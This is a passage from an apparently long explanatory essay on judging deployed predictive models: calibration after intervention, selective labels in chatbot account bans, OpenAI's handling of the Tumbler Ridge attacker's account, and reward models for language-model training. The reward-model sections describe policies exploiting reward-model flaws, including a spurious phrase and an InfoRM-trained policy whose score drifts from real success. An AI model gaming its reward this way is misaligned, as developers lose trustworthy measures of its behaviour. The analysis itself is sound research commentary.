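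The radiotherapy result could also occur when an AI company rations human review. Suppose its staff have always read every appeal against a ban, and the company now trains a model to predict which appeals will succeed. The model gives half of 10,000 appeals a high score and half a low one. Staff would reinstate 20% of the high-scoring users and 4% of the low-scoring ones. To save time, the company starts rejecting low-scoring appeals automatically. This leaves 200 users banned whom a reviewer would have reinstated. But the model's AUC rises from 0.69 to 0.78, because no low-scoring appeal can now succeed and every low score therefore counts as correct.

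Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, imagines a system that predicts that a user will withdraw from social life. The system responds with protective language and recommends fewer unfamiliar activities, and the user becomes more isolated. The prediction then looks accurate, even though the system's response helped cause the isolation.

Overseers should be cautious about applying the table to real systems, because few replace a policy of treating everyone or no one, and most predictors use many features. The table also fails if the mix of cases changes. If the share of the hospital's patients with slow tumours rose from half to 90%, the AUC under the old rule would fall from 0.60 to 0.54, even if the survival rate in each group stayed the same. An analyst who applied the top row to that fall would conclude that the model had helped patients, though nobody's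 treatment had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging a model that has already been deployed without a proper evaluation. For new models, they prefer a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and withholds it from the rest.

### What stable calibration shows

Checking calibration would have revealed a problem with the radiotherapy model, which predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% survived after deployment. This suggests that an overseer should monitor calibration as well as AUC, but a second theorem in the paper limits what the overseer can conclude from good calibration.

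The theorem concerns a model that is calibrated on the old data and a new rule that treats the two groups differently. The model stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, for each group, either the treatment has not changed or it has no effect on the outcome. Calibration before deployment means that each group's forecast equals its old outcome rate, and calibration afterwards means that the same forecast equals its new rate. The two rates must then be equal, so deploying the model has not changed the average outcome in either group.

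In the paper's summary, such models "are useless for decision-making", but in its list of highlights they only "may be useless". The weaker wording is right, as a small change to the radiotherapy case shows. Suppose the hospital forecasts death instead of survival and treats only patients whose risk is above 50%. With everyone on radiotherapy, the risk is 60% for fast tumours and 40% for slow ones, so patients with fast tumours keep the treatment and patients with slow tumours lose a treatment that did not improve their survival. Overall survival stays at 50%, the AUC stays at 0.60 and both forecasts remain correct, while 500 people avoid severe side effects.

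The theorem still holds in this case, because survival has not changed. But a decision can be worth making for reasons other than its effect on the forecast outcome, as Kleinberg and colleagues' prediction term allows. The same would be true if an AI company found that manual checks on low-risk users prevented nothing and stopped delaying their accounts for them. Stable calibration would then be reassuring, because if harm among those users had risen, the forecasts would have been too low.

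Calibration can also stay stable when people's outcomes change, because it concerns averages among people with the same score. If an intervention cut the risk from 30% to 10% for half the users scored 0.3 and raised it to 50% for the other half, the average would still be 30%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave for later work the case where a rule harms a subgroup that the model's features do not distinguish.

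Good calibration before deployment can also mislead a decision maker. In an example from *2-Step Agent* (2026), a decision maker intends to give a treatment that works, then sees a perfectly calibrated forecast that is better than expected. If past patients had received a lot of the treatment, the good forecast would be evidence that it helps. The decision maker wrongly believes those patients received little, concludes the treatment does harm, and switches to the worse option. Knowing the true treatment history would have prevented the mistake. For similar reasons, van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state the treatment conditions under which their forecasts hold.

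### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

An effective intervention can make the forecast that prompted it look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the prediction looks just like a false alarm in the records.

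In the table, this is the bottom row with a falling AUC. For example, a company might have 1,000 users with a 30% risk of harm and another 1,000 with a 5% risk. It used to help nobody, but now it helps the high-risk group, which lowers their risk to 5% as well. The number of users harmed falls from 350 to 100. The AUC also falls, from 0.72 to 0.50, the same as random guessing, and the forecasts for the high-risk group are now six times too high. If the company judged the score by its accuracy and switched it off, 250 more users would be harmed.

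van Amsterdam and colleagues call such models "beneficial self-defeating". They suggest that this possibility sheds new light on results like those of a 2021 study that tested a widely used sepsis model in hospitals. A low AUC after deployment may mean that the model was never any good, or that staff acted on it successfully. To help tell these apart, Balcarcel and colleagues propose recording how often staff follow a model's recommendations. If they seldom do, successful treatment is a poor explanation for the missing events. If they usually do, it becomes a plausible one, though the records still do not show what would have happened without the alerts.

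Something similar can happen when developers train a language model and check its outputs with a verifier, a predictor that scores whether an answer meets some requirement. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied school mathematics problems where an answer had to be in the required format and also meet the rest of the task's requirements. One verifier scored only the format. Training raised the model's success rate from 30% to 65%, while the verifier's AUC for telling successes from failures fell from 0.92 to 0.51.

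The verifier had hardly changed in its ability to spot bad formatting. When the researchers compared successes only with badly formatted answers, its AUC was still 0.995. What had changed was the reason for failure. Before training, 16% of failed answers had the right format, and afterwards 96% did. A perfect format checker ranks every badly formatted answer below every success, but it cannot separate a success from a failure whose format is right, and AUC counts each such tie as half. If q is the share of failures with the right format, the best a perfect checker can score is

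AUC = 1 − q/2,

which falls from 0.92 to 0.52 as q goes from 0.16 to 0.96. The policy had learned to format its answers, so there were few formatting failures left for the verifier to catch.

A developer who interpreted the drop as a sign of decay might retrain the verifier on the policy's latest outputs. In experiments on electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that a verifier retrained on whether the whole task had succeeded let through more violations of the requirement it was meant to enforce. Keeping enough of the relevant failures in the training data prevented this.

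### Blocked requests and banned users

In the cases so far, an analyst could observe an outcome for everyone, but many interventions remove the outcome that would show whether they were justified. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge releases them. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail who would have returned, no record shows the mistake.

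The missing outcomes all come from one kind of decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could use repayment records to check which was right. It couldn't do this when the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because no loan had been made. A bad loan also costs the lender money and appears in its accounts, while a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant, and that harm goes unrecorded.

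A company that blocks requests or bans users has the same gap in its records. It may later discover an attacker its classifier missed, but a harmless user it bans has no chance to prove harmless. Staff can read the banned user's conversations and judge whether the text broke the rules, but they cannot see what the user would have done next. False positive rates in published tests come from cases with known answers, which live requests don't have. For example, *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, can count a block as a false positive because the blocked prompt was already labeled benign.

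According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the following six months. These totals don't show how much of the increase came from more misuse, better detection or more mistakes. Anthropic reversed about a tenth of the bans that users appealed. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrong bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. Both assumptions are probably false, and the published figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

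The gap also makes it hard to evaluate a more lenient rule. Suppose a classifier blocks 10,000 of every million requests, and a proposed replacement would let 4,000 of those through. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the 4,000 could be attacks. D'Amour explains that the range for an untested AI system depends on exactly this group, the cases that the current system rejects and the new one would accept.

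Researchers can narrow the range if they know enough about past decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between judges, since lenient judges release defendants whom stricter ones would have jailed. A company with a single automatic threshold has no such differences to use. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers when the person deciding may have known things that the records leave out, unless it adds the usual assumptions for identification. A fully automatic block avoids this problem because the company has all of the classifier's inputs, but it still blocks every case above the threshold.

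Comparing two rules is easier than counting the errors of one. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and others that applies when an organisation randomly assigns cases to two decision systems. For example, a company might use each of two rules on a million requests. The looser rule blocks 10,000 and lets 300 attacks through, while the stricter one blocks 14,000 and lets 200 through. Because the requests were assigned at random, each rule faced about the same number of attacks, so the stricter rule stopped about 100 more. The other 3,900 or so of its extra blocks must have been harmless requests. The company has to be able to detect the attacks that get through to make this comparison, and it still does not know how many harmless requests either rule blocks in total.

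Another approach is to ask experts to guess the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment kept doctors from seeing whether they would have recovered. It measures accuracy in the usual way for patients with known outcomes and uses the experts' guesses for the rest. Investigators could likewise estimate what banned users would have done, but their guesses might reflect the same beliefs that led to the bans.

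When developers retrain a predictor on the records it helped to create, the training data lack outcomes for the cases it blocked. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) cites evidence that models trained on the outcomes of released defendants do worse on groups that judges had often denied bail, because the data contain too few people from those groups. Using the old decisions to fill in the missing outcomes can be worse. If developers label every blocked request as harmful, a new classifier gets its best score by blocking the same requests, including the harmless ones.

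Balcarcel and colleagues use ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to illustrate how retraining can deepen a model's error. In their invented case, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so such patients don't receive it, and they die. Developers then retrain the model on these deaths, and it predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell because it hasn't recently treated patients like these with it.

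## Flagging dangerous chatbot users: the choice a risk score leaves open

Companies seldom learn what a banned user goes on to do. In one case where the outcome is known, a person killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned that person's ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier but had not told the police. The province is now suing the company.

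### What happened and what is in dispute

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack. An automated system detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the company's policy was to report conversations that showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Global News reported that the Canadian police heard about the account only after the shooting. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT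 account and reported that too.

OpenAI doesn't dispute these facts, but what happened inside the company is less certain. The Next Web (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, writes that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in lawsuits in California allege the company overruled its safety team, which had found a credible risk of gun violence.

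British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage, the province's main allegations are that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff and that a warning to the police could have prevented the attack. The first allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general also says OpenAI refused to share the attacker's chat history. Without it, outsiders can't judge how alarming the conversations were.

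OpenAI had defended its decision in the February letter, saying that the case fell short of its threshold and that it must also protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who do no harm. But it had already loosened the threshold. O'Leary wrote that the company had started revising its criteria several months earlier with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. OpenAI may now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and under these criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI changed its decision rule, but the evidence about that account and the accuracy of the system that flagged it are the same as before.

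If the looser criteria took effect before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might then have contacted the police in time. O'Leary's letter does not mention any such review.

### Was the flag right?

Whether the flag was right depends on what it was supposed to predict. Reviewers agreed that the user had broken the rules, so it was right about the conversations. It would also have been right as a forecast that the user would commit violence one day, but wrong as a forecast of an imminent attack, since the attack came more than seven months later. OpenAI's reviewers may therefore have applied their threshold correctly, and the mistake may have been to require an imminent threat at all.

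Nobody can tell from one case how often such flags are right. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence, and a classifier flags 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 100,000 |
| Missed or correctly ignored | 1 | About 99.9 million |

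Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, even though the classifier is excellent by the usual measures, with an AUC of at least 0.989. Alfano and colleagues' probe for cyber misuse had a false positive rate more than five times as high as this classifier's, even on ordinary coding sessions. To make half of the flags correct without missing more attackers, developers would have to cut the classifier's false positive rate from one in 1,000 to about one in a million.

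Human review helps a great deal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. OpenAI investigates a smaller group of cases more deeply and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk. Suppose that reviewers escalate 80% of the flagged users who are planning violence and 0.5% of the others. They would escalate 79 planners and 500 other people, so about one in seven of the people escalated would be dangerous. Real reviewers may do worse, because the violent fiction or angry joke that misled the classifier can also mislead a person.

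### Which action would have lowered the risk?

A company that has narrowed 100 million users down to 579 still has to decide what to do about them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that everyone planning violence will attack unless someone intervenes. The risk p in any group is then the share of its members who are planning violence. If an attack does harm H, and an action removes a share e of the risk at a cost of c for each person it affects, the action is better than doing nothing when

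p × e × H > c, or equivalently p > c / (eH).

The classifier and the reviewers help the company estimate p. However accurate they are, they don't estimate e or c, which both differ from one action to another. For a police referral, c includes officers' time and the distress of an innocent person who finds police at the door. In the invented figures below, an attack does 1,000,000 units of harm.

| Action | Share of risk removed | Cost per person | Better than nothing when risk exceeds |
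|---|---|---|---|
| Contact by a trained counsellor | 10% | 20 | 0.02% |
| Ban | 2% | 50 | 0.25% |
| Police referral | 40% | 10,000 | 2.5% |

Among all users the classifier flagged, the risk is about 0.1%, which is high enough to justify contact but too low for a ban or a referral. Among the 579 whom reviewers escalated, the risk is nearly 14%, and all three actions are better than doing nothing. If the company can choose only one, it should refer them, because referral has a net benefit of about 45,000 units per person, compared with 14,000 for contact. Referral becomes the best choice at a risk of about 3.3%. This is somewhat higher than the 2.5% in the table because choosing referral means giving up the benefits of contact.

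Now suppose police referrals remove only 15% of the risk, perhaps because officers can do little about someone who has not committed a crime. The net benefit of referring the same 579 people falls to about 10,500 units each, and contact becomes the better choice. Their risk has not changed, so a more accurate classifier would not have revealed that referrals are less effective. The company would need to know how much police referrals reduce risk, and for whom, since the people at highest risk may not be the ones an action helps most.

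In the Tumbler Ridge case, the ban is the only action whose result is known, and it did not prevent the attack. British Columbia claims that warning the police could have prevented it, but nobody observed what a warning would have done. The police had apparently dealt with the attacker before, according to Tech Newsday. That might have led officers to take a warning more seriously, but their earlier contact had not prevented the attack. It is also unknown whether talking to a counsellor would have helped.

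OpenAI has since added actions between a ban and doing nothing. It can notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, and in April it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI said ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Each of these actions needs its own threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI says it is still working on how to recognise warning signs and on when and how to intervene.

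### What the ban did to later visibility

After closing the account, OpenAI could no longer see any further conversations there. Its system for detecting banned users who return did not identify the second account. O'Leary does not say what the attacker used that account for, so it is unclear whether OpenAI missed further warnings. Bans hide outcomes, as in the selective labels problem, and can also remove information that would have gone into the next forecast.

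If 30% of attackers would reveal a definite plan if their accounts stayed open, and telling the police then would prevent 40% of those attacks, watching the accounts would prevent 12% of all attacks, six times as many as the ban in the table. If only 3% revealed a plan, watching would prevent 1.2%, fewer than the ban. OpenAI may have the records to estimate how often users reveal more over time, at least for accounts it flagged and left open.

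Companies still have strong reasons to ban such users. The chatbot might help them prepare an attack, and prolonged monitoring of someone who may have committed no crime is a serious intrusion. A company can also ban a user and tell the police, who may be able to follow up when the company no longer can. But if it bans the user and tells nobody, as OpenAI did in June 2025, there may be no one left watching for signs of an attack.

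### Do police referrals help?

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and said the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement gives no figures for earlier quarters or for arrests or charges. It also leaves out how many referrals concerned threats to specific people, and how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

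OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI informed the Brazilian government. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

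The Brazilian referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail over something he would never have done. The arrest shows that the authorities took the information seriously, but not that an attack would otherwise have followed. The dates imply that the arrest was in June, so the referral behind it belongs to the second quarter and is not among the 200 that OpenAI counted.

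To find out whether referrals help, researchers would need to compare what happened to the people OpenAI referred with what happened to similar people it did not refer. If few of the 200 later attacked anyone, that could be because the referrals prevented attacks or because most of those people were never dangerous. Researchers would also need records of what the police did after each referral, whether the person was later violent, and what harm the referral did to people who posed no threat. Much of this information is in police files rather than OpenAI's.

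Researchers could use OpenAI's change of criteria to compare later violence among similar users before and after the change, since OpenAI would now also refer to the police some users it would once only have banned. They would have to account for the other safeguards that OpenAI introduced in the same period. Comparing cases just above and just below the current threshold, as the Wisconsin schools study did, would largely avoid that problem.

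The groups may still be too small to measure the effect of referrals. If 1% of the people referred would have attacked without a referral and 0.6% attack despite one, researchers would need about 9,000 people in each group to estimate the difference with a standard error one-third its size. At 200 referrals a quarter, that would take more than 11 years. If the risks were 10% and 6%, it would take about one year. Researchers could learn sooner whether referrals lead to some earlier step, such as the police removing weapons from a home, but they would have to assume that this step prevents violence.

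OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, including how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Those figures would make the system easier to scrutinise, but they would not show the effect of a referral unless OpenAI also reported what happened afterwards.

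### The duty to warn and the harms of over-referral

The argument for a duty to warn is that a chatbot company may be the only organisation that knows about a threat, while the police have powers and local knowledge that the company lacks. A company that pays nothing when it misses an attack also has little financial reason to look hard for threats. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a legal article, proposes a law that would require companies to report clear threats. It concedes that the law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it was not obvious that an attack was imminent, and suggests that an independent body of experts decide such cases.

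The argument against reporting users to the police is that most people who write about violence are harmless, and some are in distress. A visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Users who expect a visit may also stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, and then it can't direct them to help. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) calls for AI companies to be more open about their practices instead of sending more reports to the police.

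Lawsuits and reporting laws could also push companies to refer too many people if they penalise only missed attacks. Suppose the company in the example relaxes its review and refers 90 planners instead of 79, but also 5,000 harmless people instead of 500. Only about 1 in 400 of the added people is dangerous, although the rate among everyone referred is about 1 in 57, which may sound acceptable for so grave a threat. Even if referrals remove 40% of the risk, 1 in 400 is a tenth of the level at which a referral is worthwhile in the table. A company that could be sued for missing the 11 extra planners, but not for referring the 4,500 extra harmless people, would still have good reason to refer them all.

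An independent body would have less reason to err in that direction. It could also follow up on cases from several companies, including those it chose not to refer, and so collect outcome data that no single company has.

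## Reward models: from predicting preferences to training a model

A risk score for a chatbot user leads to a decision about one person, whereas a reward model's scores affect every answer a language model writes after training. A reward model that predicts preferences well but is a poor guide for training can therefore affect all of the language model's users. This can happen because raters' comparisons of existing answers may not show what people would think of new ones, or because even a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can make training extremely slow.

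### From comparisons to a trained policy

The Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the logistic function, so only the difference between the two scores matters. Developers set the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising

−Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

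where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l is the one they rejected. A pair adds 0.31 to this sum if the chosen answer scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would leave the training loss unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the comparisons therefore cannot fix the absolute level of a score. If an answer to a medical question scores 3 and an answer to a coding question scores 2, the medical answer is not necessarily better. A rule like "block every answer that scores below 2" would have no basis in the data.

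Developers then train the policy π. They start from a reference model, π_ref, which has usually learned from examples of good answers, and maximise

E_x { E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's answers, and λ sets the price of drift. For any one prompt, the policy that maximises this objective is

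π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

A score gap of 0.1 between two answers has very different consequences for prediction and for training. As a prediction, it means raters would choose the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. In training with λ = 0.05, it raises the policy's odds of writing that answer rather than the other by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

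The reward model learned to predict raters' choices between answers that a model had already written. When developers use it to train another model, its scores determine which answers that model learns to write. A monitor's score takes on the same role when developers include it in the reward as a penalty. Suppose a flaw in the reward model adds half a point to any answer that contains a certain phrase, and one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers contains it. The flaw could reverse at most about one comparison in 5,000, so it would barely lower measured accuracy. But if λ is 0.05 and answers with the phrase are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, about 69% of the optimal policy's answers will contain it. Developers usually stop training well before the optimum, which limits the damage.

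### Answers as treatments

To use a reward model in this way, developers need to know how people would judge answers they haven't seen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a potential-outcomes problem. The treatment is the prompt x and the two answers, y and y′, that a rater sees. The outcome L(x; y, y′) is 1 if the rater would choose y and 0 if they would choose y′. Every rater has a potential outcome for every possible comparison, but the records contain only a few of these outcomes.

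As with other interventions, identifying the average outcome requires that the comparisons raters saw were as good as random (unconfoundedness) and that every combination of prompt and answers had some chance of appearing (positivity). It also requires consistency, which means that the recorded choice is the rater's potential outcome for the comparison they saw. Together, these assumptions imply that

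E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′],

so the observed share of raters choosing y is also the share who would choose it if developers showed everyone that comparison.

Positivity cannot realistically hold for whole texts, because almost every possible answer is missing from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as correctness, length and tone, determines how much people like an answer. Developers then need only "latent positivity", meaning that every combination of those features had some chance of appearing. A reward model can then judge a new answer from old ones with the same features. But some combinations are rare. Complete answers tend to be long, so the data may include few that are both complete and short, even though a developer might want the policy to write them.

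An experiment with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers on several qualities, shows how much rare combinations matter. The researchers made up a preference rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons in which these two qualities were correlated to different degrees. They tested the models on new comparisons like those in training, and separately on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

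| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is the realistic one. A developer who ran an ordinary held-out test would see accuracy fall by only 1.5 points compared with uncorrelated data, while accuracy on the conflicting pairs falls by almost 5. With unlimited data the reward model could still learn the right weights, because some conflicting pairs always remain. But a policy trained to raise its score may well find answers that do well on one quality and badly on the other, and the reward model scores those answers least accurately.

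### When users write their own prompts

Many companies collect preferences by showing users two answers to their own questions, which makes unconfoundedness doubtful. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about specialised topics and receive answers full of jargon, which they like because of their expertise. Other people ask simpler questions and get plainer answers. The data then link jargon to approval partly because of who was asking. A reward model that learned this link could predict the experts' choices well and still train the policy to give jargon to a worried patient who asks an unusual question.

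Developers can avoid this by assigning prompts to raters at random. Otherwise they have to adjust for the relevant facts about each user, which requires knowing those facts and having data on every kind of user with every kind of prompt.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when such data are scarce. They used a well-known dataset in which raters judged answers to ordinary requests by how helpful they were and answers to provocative requests by how harmless they were. Earlier researchers had added synthetic labels that apply the other standard to each set of answers, so the pair could vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (as in the original data). They gave every reward model the applicable objective as an input and trained each on 30,000 comparisons.

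The standard reward model took the objective as an additional input. An "adversarial" version had a separate output for each objective and was also trained to avoid encoding which type of prompt it was scoring.

| Prompts that match the objective in training | Standard, matched test | Standard, mismatched test | Adversarial, matched test | Adversarial, mismatched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
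| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As confounding gets worse, accuracy on matched prompts rises by two or three points, while accuracy on mismatched prompts falls towards chance. A company that collected fully confounded data and held some back for testing would have only matched prompts to test on, so it would see only the higher figure.

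The adversarial design helps when at least a tenth of the training data are mismatched. At 100% it does no better than the standard model, because no architecture can supply the missing comparisons. Companies are worse off than these researchers because they seldom know what each user was trying to achieve. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons and generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, so that the choice between them shows the effect of that feature.

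### A reward model built to ignore irrelevant features

Better data are expensive, so several research groups have tried to train more robust reward models on the data they already have. For example, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) presents CausalRM, which is designed to work without a list of the features it should ignore.

A standard reward model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score from all of them. CausalRM compresses that list into two parts, with 128 numbers meant to hold whatever determines people's preferences and 512 meant to hold the rest, such as length or flattery. Only the 128 numbers feed into the score. The researchers also train a small network to predict preferences from the other 512, while adjusting the rest of the model to make those predictions fail. Another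 small network is trained to reconstruct the original list from both parts, which keeps the model from discarding information. Further penalties limit how much each part can hold.

To test whether the scores for mathematics problems responded to correctness, Yang and colleagues edited the answers. They replaced the final result in correct solutions with a wrong one, leaving everything else unchanged, and replaced wrong results with correct ones. They made 100 edits of each kind on each of seven datasets. A reward model that responds to correctness should give a lower score after the first kind of edit and a higher score after the second.

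The table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model and two other designs. InfoRM compresses the list of numbers without splitting it, and GoalRM learns to distinguish solutions by whether they are heading towards a correct result. The accuracy figures are averages over the five datasets that differed from the training data.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Score fell when a right result became wrong | Score rose when a wrong result became right | Problems the policy solved after training |
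|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 65.0% | 63.7% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 29.1% | 27.6% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% | 89.6% |

The four reward models differ by less than 4 points in accuracy, but the policies trained on them differ by almost 40 points. The policy trained with InfoRM solved far fewer problems than the 80.0% it solved before training. It increasingly produced incomplete solutions, often without a final result in the required format, and the gap between its InfoRM score and its real success rate kept growing. Accuracy on these datasets did not predict this failure, since InfoRM ranked slightly more pairs correctly than GoalRM, but the edits did distinguish the two models. Four reward models are too few to establish how well such a test predicts training results, but any developer has the resources to run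 it before training.

The edit test works for mathematics because everyone agrees that the final result should affect the score. For advice or conversation, developers would first have to agree on which edits should change it. Yang and colleagues instead tested dialogue with a feature that should not affect the score. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. On test data where the phrase appeared equally often in both, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than with clean training data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

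This result is encouraging, but calling the method "causal" overstates what it does. Its training objective favors any information in the 128 numbers that helps predict preferences, including an irrelevant phrase that happens to correlate with them. The paper proves that a model can recover the true causes of preference under conditions that include having data from several settings in which the irrelevant features vary, and a representation that does not depend on the setting. CausalRM's training objective does not enforce this independence. The evidence that it ignores irrelevant features therefore comes from the tests, which cover a few features that researchers already knew to check.

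### Whether an instrumental variable could help

Economists often deal with confounding with the help of an instrumental variable, which changes the treatment at random and affects the outcome only through the treatment. For instance, to learn whether an optional course improves exam results, a college might give travel vouchers to randomly chosen students. The vouchers raise attendance and should have no other effect on exam results.

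Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the same remedy for reward models that respond to surface features such as length and bullet points. The treatment D is the quality of a response, the outcome Y is people's true preference, and the instrument Z is a response template, assigned at random, that constrains the format independently of the content. The estimated effect of quality on preference is then

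Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D).

Random assignment makes the template independent of who is asking and what they like. The other two requirements are harder to meet. The template must change the quality of the response, and it must affect preferences only through that change. A template that leaves the content alone does not change quality, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. If the template does change quality, it also changes how the response looks, and raters' reactions to appearance are the problem the method is supposed to solve.

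Even a small direct effect of format on approval can cause a large error in the estimated effect of quality. Suppose that one unit of quality raises approval by 10 percentage points. A bullet-point template improves quality by 0.1 units, which adds 1 point of approval, and its neat appearance adds another 6 points. Dividing the total of 7 points by 0.1 gives an estimated effect of 70 points per unit, seven times the true effect. The developer would also need to measure true preference, which raters' choices don't isolate because they include reactions to format.

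Random templates can still measure how much format sways raters, because comparing ratings of the same content in different formats is a randomised experiment. A credible instrument for quality would have to change the content at random without changing its appearance. But a developer who can make such changes, as Yang and colleagues did with their edits, can show raters both versions and measure the effect directly, without an instrument.

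### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Suppose that developers solved all these problems and had a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly. It could still be a poor guide for training, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the training algorithm also uses the distances between them. Razin and colleagues measure these distances with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the answers the current policy writes:

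Var_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy.

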